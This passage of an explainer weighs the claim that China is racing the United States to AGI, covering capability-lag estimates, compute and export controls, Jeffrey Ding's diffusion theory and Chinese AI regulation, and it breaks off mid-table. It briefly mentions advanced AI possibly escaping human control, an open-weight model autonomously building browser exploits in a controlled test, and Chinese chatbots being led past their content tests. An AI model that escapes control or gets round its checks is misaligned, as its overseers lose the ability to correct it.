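# Is China racing to AGI? The skeptics' case on its AI capabilities and ambitions

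## The race argument and the measured gap between US and Chinese AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American officials and technology executives commonly describe them as being in a race. They usually mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

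A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, mostly from specialized chips in data centers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed and customers pay for access.

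The race premise is the claim that China is racing toward AGI close behind the United States, so a US slowdown would give China the lead. "Hawks" here are people who accept that premise, and "skeptics" are people who dispute one or more of its factual claims. Skeptics may still think China is powerful or dangerous.

### The steps of the argument

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears a short form of the race argument from people in the AI industry, many of whom first admit that they know little about China. Thompson (2026) sets it out as a chain of logic in *How China Thinks About AI*. The chain has five steps when its unstated assumptions are included.

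1. China is close behind. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put American AI just three to six months ahead, as Curtis, in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, reported.
2. China is racing to AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an American "Manhattan Project" to get there first.
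3. Whoever arrives first gains a decisive advantage. If China wins, Senator Jim Banks warned in March 2026, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", in remarks that Senator Jim Banks's office's *Exclusive* (2026) reproduces. Bessent said in September that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", a line in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).
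4. China will not slow down. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".
5. So America cannot slow down either. When President Trump put off signing an AI order in the spring of 2026, he refused any step "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to an article that Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) republished.

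Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of this argument but changes its last step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow down because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. But he also endorsed Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead, and would let democracies slow only by the amount of the lead they hold. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Some hawks still thought he conceded too much, as in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The size of the American lead matters a good deal under Amodei's rule because it limits how much the US can slow down.

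Skeptics dispute different steps of the argument. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disputes the second, arguing that Chinese developers are racing toward efficiency, adoption and physical products. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace disputes the second and the third, and his research on Chinese regulation is relevant to the fourth. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the third on different grounds, arguing that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than reaching the frontier first.

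No fixed group disputes the first step, and officials have not settled on an answer. About six weeks after he said "three to six months", Bessent told reporters that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In June he called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

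### How many months behind?

To state a lag in months, one needs a scale that holds both countries' models. The research group Epoch AI maintains one, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into a single score. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, sits at 150 on it. For any given score,

*lag = date a Chinese model first reached the score − date an American model first reached it.*

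According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on March 25, 2025, and scored 144.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed it on July 25 with 145.3, so the lag at that score was four months.

OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, set a slightly higher bar at 146.8, and the leading Chinese releases of that autumn all fell short of it: Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 on December 1. By then, the lag at o3's score had passed seven months and was still growing. The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between them, since Epoch's range for the July Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. Epoch finds that the lag since 2023 has averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

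The gap is hard to measure partly because progress comes in jumps, when companies release new models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. The first compares the lagging model with the nearest frontier model below it. For the July Qwen model, that is Gemini, which gives a gap of four months. The second uses the nearest frontier model above it, o3, which gives a gap of 100 days. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compares those.

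Changes in the frontier's pace also complicate trend lines. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. More recently it has moved faster. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of 20 points. A gap of eight points equals about seven months at the old pace and a little under five at the new one. Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones in the first months of 2026, and put the lag at four months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair stand-in for the national gap, though it leaves out any closed Chinese model that did better.

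Other measures give different estimates of the gap. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. But that percentage doesn't measure time, and when strong models cluster near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent months of work. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

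The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, also published an evaluation in May 2026, which was discussed online under the title *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter read the results as showing that the Chinese company DeepSeek tunes its models for public benchmarks and that they do worse on tasks they have not seen. The same commenter offered a less charitable reading, that the US government finds American models best on tests only it can run. Both readings could be partly true. Private tests are the best guard against models tuned for public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check them.

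These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic released its Mythos model to very few users in April 2026, for example. Public rankings miss such models until testers get access, so the true American frontier is probably somewhat ahead of the published one. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but they likely have less in reserve because they release the weights of most of their leading systems.

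Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats distillation as only a partial explanation for Chinese performance, since the method has limits and the labs publish technical advances that American AI leaders recognize as real. To the extent that distillation does explain the results, the lag measures how quickly Chinese labs can absorb American work rather than how quickly they could do it alone. Hawks seldom consider that a lab relying on its rival's outputs would also lose some of its own speed if the rival slowed down.

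So most estimates put China four to nine months behind, and Bessent's "three to six" is at the low end. China is behind by months rather than years, so the first step of the argument holds when the gap is measured in time.

### The gap in compute

In hardware, however, the United States has a large lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese developers have far less money. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, raised around $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

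Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest data centers, a site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch tracks through satellite images of its buildings and cooling towers. In August 2026 the site held the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 1% of what the four American companies plan to spend this year. Horinger has grown fast, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but Epoch expects it to reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

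Chip supply is the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, these changes would reduce Nvidia's overall lead in compute from roughly 200-fold to roughly 100-fold. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

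American export controls are a large part of why Chinese AI developers often cannot get enough advanced chips. The Biden administration restricted sales of these chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra 2025). He also thought the Biden measures were too slow. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Nvidia and Sacks disagree and argue that America wins when the world, including China, runs on American chips.

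The Trump administration has relaxed export controls on Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful chip. By May 2026 it had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing has meanwhile limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, which is odd if it wants AGI first at any price. Trade data also suggest that about $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The compute gap is therefore partly a policy choice and could shrink.

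Hawks reasonably reply that Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware. Epoch estimates that Alibaba trained its July 2025 Qwen model with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released two weeks later, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 14 times as many, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. The two models' scores differed by less than five points. Chinese engineers achieve this with designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and with less precise numbers that take up less memory. China also has more labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier labs against a changing group of dozens in China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers,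 who let American companies solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then piggyback on the results.

Following is easier than leading, though, and Chinese developers have been following for the past three years. No Chinese model has yet topped Epoch's index. A country short of chips also has less compute to run its models after training. That shortage should hurt more if AI systems take over AI research, because those systems will need data centers to run on. If Amodei is right that this has begun, compute may matter more from now on than it did in 2025.

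### Would the first to arrive win everything?

Even a lag of a few months is alarming only if being first brings a lasting advantage, known in Washington as a "decisive strategic advantage". This idea spread among Biden officials after ChatGPT's release in 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Transformer traces the strategy of choking China's chip supply to these ideas.

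In his interview with Thompson, Sheehan agrees with the hawks that the US and China face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to press on whatever the other does, even if both would be safer holding back. But he doubts that winning would bring as much power as they claim. He paraphrases Bessent as saying that a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the US permanently subservient. Sheehan says people who work on nuclear security find that very hard to accept.

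In his September essay, Amodei argues that if China led in AI, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The education writer Stefan Bauschard responds in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a drone fleet also requires minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a higher benchmark score does not provide. A lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, and lasts long enough to be used. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would remain an obedient weapon of the state.

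Cyberattacks are where hawks can explain how a short lead would matter. Representative Brian Mast has argued that even six days matter, because whoever has the better model first can use that time to fix security holes or exploit them. There is some evidence that the danger is real. In a controlled offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. It developed them by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. But GLM 5.3 is some months behind the frontier, and anyone can download it. If it can do this, staying ahead does not keep the capability out of other hands, and the leader's edge in any one skill looks temporary.

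Recursive self-improvement would make a head start permanent if each generation of AI built the next one faster and the leader kept pulling away. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and the current evidence is thin. Epoch's researchers note that Fable 5.2 scored above trend but call it just one data point. Recursive self-improvement would also favor the United States, which has seven times as much compute as China. Bauschard sees a danger in that as well, and cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Beijing came to believe American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

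## Jeffrey Ding on how technology spreads, and whether China is slow at it

Jeffrey Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, thinks the US government is preparing for the wrong race. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and found that the countries that came out ahead were the ones that put new technology to use most widely, whoever had invented it. Applying this to AI, he concluded that the United States is better placed than China. A good number of people accept his historical finding but reject his conclusion about AI, because they think China is the country that is good at putting AI to use.

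### How the theory works

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy ends up using, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, he gave three signs of one: it keeps improving, it has many uses, and its full benefits come only after the industries that use it have changed. Electric vehicles don't qualify because they only provide transport.

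The theory has four steps. A general-purpose technology appears, usually with contributions from several advanced countries, so no country can keep it to itself. For decades it does little for productivity, because firms have to work out how to use it. Firms do this faster in countries with many competent engineers. Those countries' economies then grow faster for years, and their political and military influence grows too.

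Early electric factories show why new technology takes so long to raise productivity. Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept driving every machine through the same shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory to suit, Ding explained on the New Bazaar podcast, in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). American productivity did not rise until four decades after the first dynamo, he told the South China Morning Post in *China vs. USA* (2026).

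How fast a technology spreads depends on many things, including a country's wealth, openness to trade and competition between firms, but Ding puts most weight on skills. When a country needs to spread a technology widely, he writes, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". His example from China is Yuan Wenkai, a vocational school graduate who became an expert in running automated warehouses for a logistics company that Alibaba controls. Yuan will probably never invent a new kind of AI, but an economy needs many people like him to benefit much from AI.

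Ding is arguing against an older view, leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry. The country earns near-monopoly profits from exports until others catch up, and reinvests them at home. Ding compares this to a company that comes up with the iPhone and has a few years before its rivals have smartphones too. A government that believes this theory will fund elite research and stop its best inventions from leaking abroad. Ding sees American export controls on chips as an attempt to stop such leaks. A government that agrees with Ding will instead train more engineers, help small firms adopt new tools and welcome foreign students.

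### The United States and Germany, 1870–1914

The second industrial revolution is a good test because the two theories point to different winners. Germany led the world in chemicals, a major new industry, and had the better scientists. American universities were so far behind that the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. The leading-sector theory implies that Germany should have replaced Britain as the leading economy.

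The United States did so instead. Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal and wood precisely enough for manufacturers to make interchangeable parts. If a rifle broke, its owner could now replace one part and keep the rest. This method became known as the American system of manufacturing, and it spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and almost every other branch of industry. American firms were much keener than European firms to adopt the machines, and American schools trained a wider base of mechanical engineers who could make them work, though American machines were not necessarily more advanced. Even in chemistry, the United States did well by using basic chemical processes across many industries.

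Ding makes a similar argument about Britain in the first industrial revolution. France produced many of the period's major inventions, but British workers knew more applied mechanics on average, so cheap iron and machinery spread faster in Britain. In the late twentieth century, Japan dominated consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry but fell behind the United States in adopting computers, partly because it could not train or attract enough software engineers.

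The Japanese case is open to dispute. In a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people, whereas China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its total output. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's now. That shows Japan was a serious challenger, but it doesn't really show that computers, rather than population, kept Japan from going further.

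Daniel Drezner objected that people can recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Twenty years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to be the next one. Ding concedes that forecasting is hard but points to patents as an early clue. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. On this evidence, AI looks like a reasonable bet to be a general-purpose technology.

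### Measuring China's diffusion deficit

Ding (2024, first published online in 2023) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that a country much better at inventing technology than at spreading it is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest. He calls this gap a diffusion deficit. His main example is the Soviet Union. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of its economy, and it had launched the first satellite, but Soviet firms had little reason to adopt new technology as long as they met production targets.

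Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China has the same problem. To measure it, he took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and sorted the indicators into two groups. Innovation capacity includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three companies. Diffusion capacity includes how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's global ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

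| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China's gap between its innovation and diffusion rankings is large, at 33.4 places, but the United States has a gap of 15, nearly half as big. One likely reason they both have a gap is that indicators based on a country's top three universities or companies favor big countries, which have more to choose from. Comparing the two countries with each other is more informative, since they are about two places apart on innovation and about 20 apart on diffusion. Some of that difference is due to China being poorer, since firms in richer countries have more money to spend on new technology, as Ding says. The result also depends on his judgment about which indicators belong in which group.

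Ding's measure for AI is the number of universities that can train competent AI engineers. A university counts if it employs at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159. Ding set the bar low because he wanted to know how many universities could train average engineers. But the measure doesn't count graduates, and a single research paper is weak evidence of how well a university teaches.

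Ding therefore told the senators that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead in AI "do not hold water". Part of his case was that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind their rivals, a judgment he had published with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao earlier that year. But most estimates now put the lag at four to nine months, so his conclusion depends much more on whether China really is slow to use AI.

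### What the newer data show

The best evidence for Ding's view is cloud computing, which he considers essential for spreading AI. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used it, over twice the Chinese rate. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites newer figures from a Chinese state-backed think tank, which put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The two sets of figures clearly measure different things, since American use can hardly have fallen from 85% to 60%, but in both the American rate is about twice the Chinese one.

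Schaefer says this is because Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies prefer to run their own data centers. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, adds that the big state companies worry about data security, and that internet censorship makes many cloud services harder for small firms to use. This leaves China with many small data centers that use scarce chips inefficiently. But low cloud use may hold back AI less than it held back earlier software, because a firm can run an open-weight model on its own servers.

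Factory robots are evidence against Ding, who listed them in his testimony among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. In 2024, China had 2,027,200 of them at work and the United States had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Some of this difference is because China has far more factory workers, but it is still hard to describe a country with two million factory robots as slow to adopt them.

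Surveys of AI use by firms give different results. CSIS cites one from July 2024 in which 83% of Chinese organizations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI, although a slightly larger share of the American organizations had fully built it into their work. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Ding would probably say that such surveys mix casual experiments with serious adoption.

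Figures for individuals are no clearer. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. The Wire China (2026) reported a slightly newer Microsoft figure of 16.3% for China, and concluded from this and other measures that Chinese adoption was well behind. But China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China had used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, which is 42.8% of the population and more than twice the number a year earlier.

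China Innovation Watch compares that 42.8% with a survey that found 54.6% of working-age Americans using generative AI, and concludes that China is behind. This comparison is unfair to China because the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, while the American one is a share of working-age adults. China has about 977 million people of working age, based on CSIS's numbers. If all 602 million users were among them, the Chinese rate would be 62%. The true rate must be lower, but it could easily match the American one.

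Neither figure measures how much people do with AI. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), based on a survey of Chinese users, describes chatbot use in China as broad but shallow. Ding's theory is mostly about firms changing how they work, which nobody has measured well in either country.

National comparisons also get harder when firms in one country use the other's models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, so a Chinese model is adding to American AI adoption. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers have built more than 100,000 variants of the open Qwen models. Luong argues that low prices and open weights attract users, whose feedback improves the models and attracts more users.

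The data show China well ahead in factory robots and well behind in cloud computing. The evidence does not show a clear leader in AI itself. Ding's claim that China has a diffusion deficit was a fair reading of data from about 2017 to 2021, but it has much less support now.

### The AI+ initiative and the case that China is ahead

Some researchers go further and say China now leads. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that China "is outpacing the United States in diffusing AI across its society", but also thinks China is pursuing AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deploying AI, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

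Much of this confidence comes from Chinese policy. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its AI+ initiative that August, with plans to use AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The target for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" is more than 70% by 2027, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), and more than 90% by 2030, according to the translation by CSET (2025). By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy". The wording doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent terminal, China could meet the targets without its firms changing much.

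The government has followed up with more detailed plans. In December 2025, eight ministries set out how industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles should use AI in production, and they want to select 1,000 companies as models. The five-year plan that began in 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum.

Hao Chen of Harvard makes the most developed argument that these efforts will work. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he agrees with Ding that a good model does not spread through an economy by itself, but he thinks China has the institutions to spread it: local governments that act on central targets, state investors that fund companies applying AI, and large manufacturers willing to try the results. Harvard D3 describes, for instance, how the city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan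 into the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car factories. Ding is more doubtful about direction from above, because officials who planned for AI in 2021 would have trained people for image recognition and missed the rise of language models.

Chen also says that humanoid robots are still clumsy, and that if they improve, the industry could well end up with too much capacity, as happened with solar panels and electric cars. The five-year plan also contains evidence for Ding's view. Ben Murphy of CSET points out in the same forum that Chinese breakthroughs come largely from state universities and institutes, which have weak links to the companies that could use them. The new plan gives this problem more prominence than the last one did, which Murphy takes as a tacit admission that it is getting worse. The AI+ targets are evidence that Beijing wants AI to spread quickly, but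 they also suggest that it hasn't yet spread as much as Beijing wants.

### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

All of Ding's cases are technologies that people had to learn to use. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked in the roundtable whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. This is the most serious problem for the theory, and Ding doesn't address it in his published reply to the reviewers.

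Ding had discussed it on The New Bazaar in 2024, saying that national security people often tell him that AI systems will soon build better AI systems, and that a country could suddenly have the equivalent of a hundred million programmers for cyberattacks. He answered that putting AI to use would still be messy, and that firms would need people to deploy and monitor it and would have to reorganize around it. But he did not claim to be sure. He was reasoning from past technologies and his critics from what they saw inside AI labs, and he thought policy needed more of both.

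Ding has been blunter about timelines. In an early 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, he joked that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". His evidence was that a well-known group of forecasters had just moved its median date for superintelligence back to 2034. A year of forecasts moving in one direction is weak evidence for or against AGI arriving soon, and by September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down because he believed that AI had begun to improve itself.

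In Ding's theory, technology spreads slowly because skilled people are scarce and because rebuilding factories, supply chains and habits of work takes time. AI that can do an engineer's work would directly ease the shortage of skilled people, and China might gain most, since on Ding's account it is the country short of engineers. Chen illustrates the second cause with Tesla, which has some of the best self-driving software in the world but needed years of work in its factories to mass-produce competitive cars. AI could speed up that kind of work, but probably not to a matter of months. So AI may well spread faster than electricity did, especially in office work, without giving the leading country an instant economic victory.

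Ding's theory does not answer hawks such as Representative Mast, who worry about a lead of even a few days, because a cyberattack does not have to wait for technology to spread through the economy. Ding told the Senate that his testimony was about economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways that AI could affect national security. He accepted that it may be right to look first at who innovates when considering military power, control of supply chains and national prestige. But he added that armed forces have a diffusion problem too, because the first country to field a new weapon can be slow to get it to the rest of its forces.

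## Matt Sheehan on how China regulates AI, and what that says about racing

Matt Sheehan, who has spent years studying Chinese AI regulations, writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that for four years China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules, and that it largely caught up with the United States in the same period. He thinks American opponents of AI rules get China wrong when they argue, as they often do, that China develops AI without restraint and that any American rule would therefore make the United States lose its lead. Qi (2026) reports one example in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China.

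### Where the rules come from

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to its origin through state media, think-tank reports and academic papers. He also talks to people who advised on the drafts.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how China makes AI rules as a funnel with four layers. First, an event such as the sudden success of ChatGPT creates a problem. The worldview of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party then shapes how officials understand the problem and which solutions they will consider. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over those solutions, and finally the ministries write the rule. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had micromanaged AI rules as he did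 Covid lockdowns, though no official would defy his stated wishes.

The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content. It knows less about AI than about censorship, so it relies on outsiders. Sheehan (2024) writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and that some of them write parts of the text.

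Sheehan's account of the term "deep synthesis" shows how much influence a company can have. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user known as Face Change Bro swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama. The clip went viral, and officials began working on rules against "deepfakes". Tencent, which owns WeChat and large film and games businesses, had reason to fear that strict rules would stifle a new industry. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan found that the new term had never before appeared in Chinese state media. The Party's Central Committee was still calling for rules on deepfakes in December 2020, but the draft rules the CAC published in January 2022 were about deep synthesis.

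Tencent's report may have led to a broader rule than the company wanted. To show how useful the technology could be, the report also covered AI-written text and image enhancement, and the regulators adopted this much wider definition along with the term. Sheehan doesn't know how the term got into the draft, and he acknowledges that the CAC might have written a broad rule anyway.

He has firmer evidence about delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them, and some died. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms later included protections for workers whose schedules are set by software. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that these protections were added because of the article.

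A government that cared only about beating America would have little reason to make rules about delivery riders. But these rules were for consumer apps, and Sheehan was writing before Chinese leaders saw AI as much in terms of national security as they do now. The debate over frontier models may be less open.

### From news feeds to chatbots

China's first binding AI regulation doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence". Its main target was news apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao, which let an algorithm choose stories for each reader. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for what the news featured, but in 2016 Toutiao's founder said his app needed no editor-in-chief. State media attacked the company, and in 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

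The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. It requires platforms to adjust their lists of hot topics to suit official values, let users turn off personalized recommendations, and avoid unreasonable price discrimination. It also created the algorithm registry, a government database where developers submit information about their training data and a security self-assessment.

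The deep synthesis regulation took effect in January 2023. It requires companies to watermark AI-generated media, add a visible label where the media might mislead people, and check both users' requests and the results. Regulators had signed it five days before ChatGPT came out, and they soon decided that chatbots needed a separate rule.

The first draft of that rule, in April 2023, required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which was effectively impossible. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that scholars published suggested changes and Baidu lobbied quietly against the draft. The CAC softened the final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must still go through a long process.

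1. The company cleans its training data. It filters out illegal content at several stages and then checks samples of what remains. Chinese analysts call this "safe in, safe out", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*.
2. It registers its algorithm in the same registry that covers news feeds. Some products need nothing more.
3. For others, the authorities require a second registration, specifically for large generative models. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes this as a "dual registration system".
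4. The model takes a test. It must answer thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and get at least 90% of them right. CAC officials also test models themselves, as Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, reported.

The 2024 testing document, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to Western regulators, while others concern Chinese history and the political system. A national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect that November.

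At first, Sheehan reports, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Approvals then sped up. The Decoder counted more than 40 approved models in the first six months. Singer and Sheehan, who count services, report 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Decoder also describes an experiment in which Chinese models could still be led into forbidden subjects despite the tests. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have become more relaxed about such slips because a chatbot answers one person at a time, while a social media post can reach millions.

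More recent rules have other aims besides censorship. Since September 2025, companies have had to add visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has also introduced strict rules for companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, and is developing safeguards for AI agents. Jobs are a newer worry. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that Party leaders fear both job losses from AI and public anxiety about them.

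### Tightening when strong, loosening when behind

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control of AI companies when it feels technologically strong and loosens control when it feels behind or the economy is weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How China saw its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
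| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | First two AI regulations, crackdown on tech companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer chatbot rules, delay to a national AI law |
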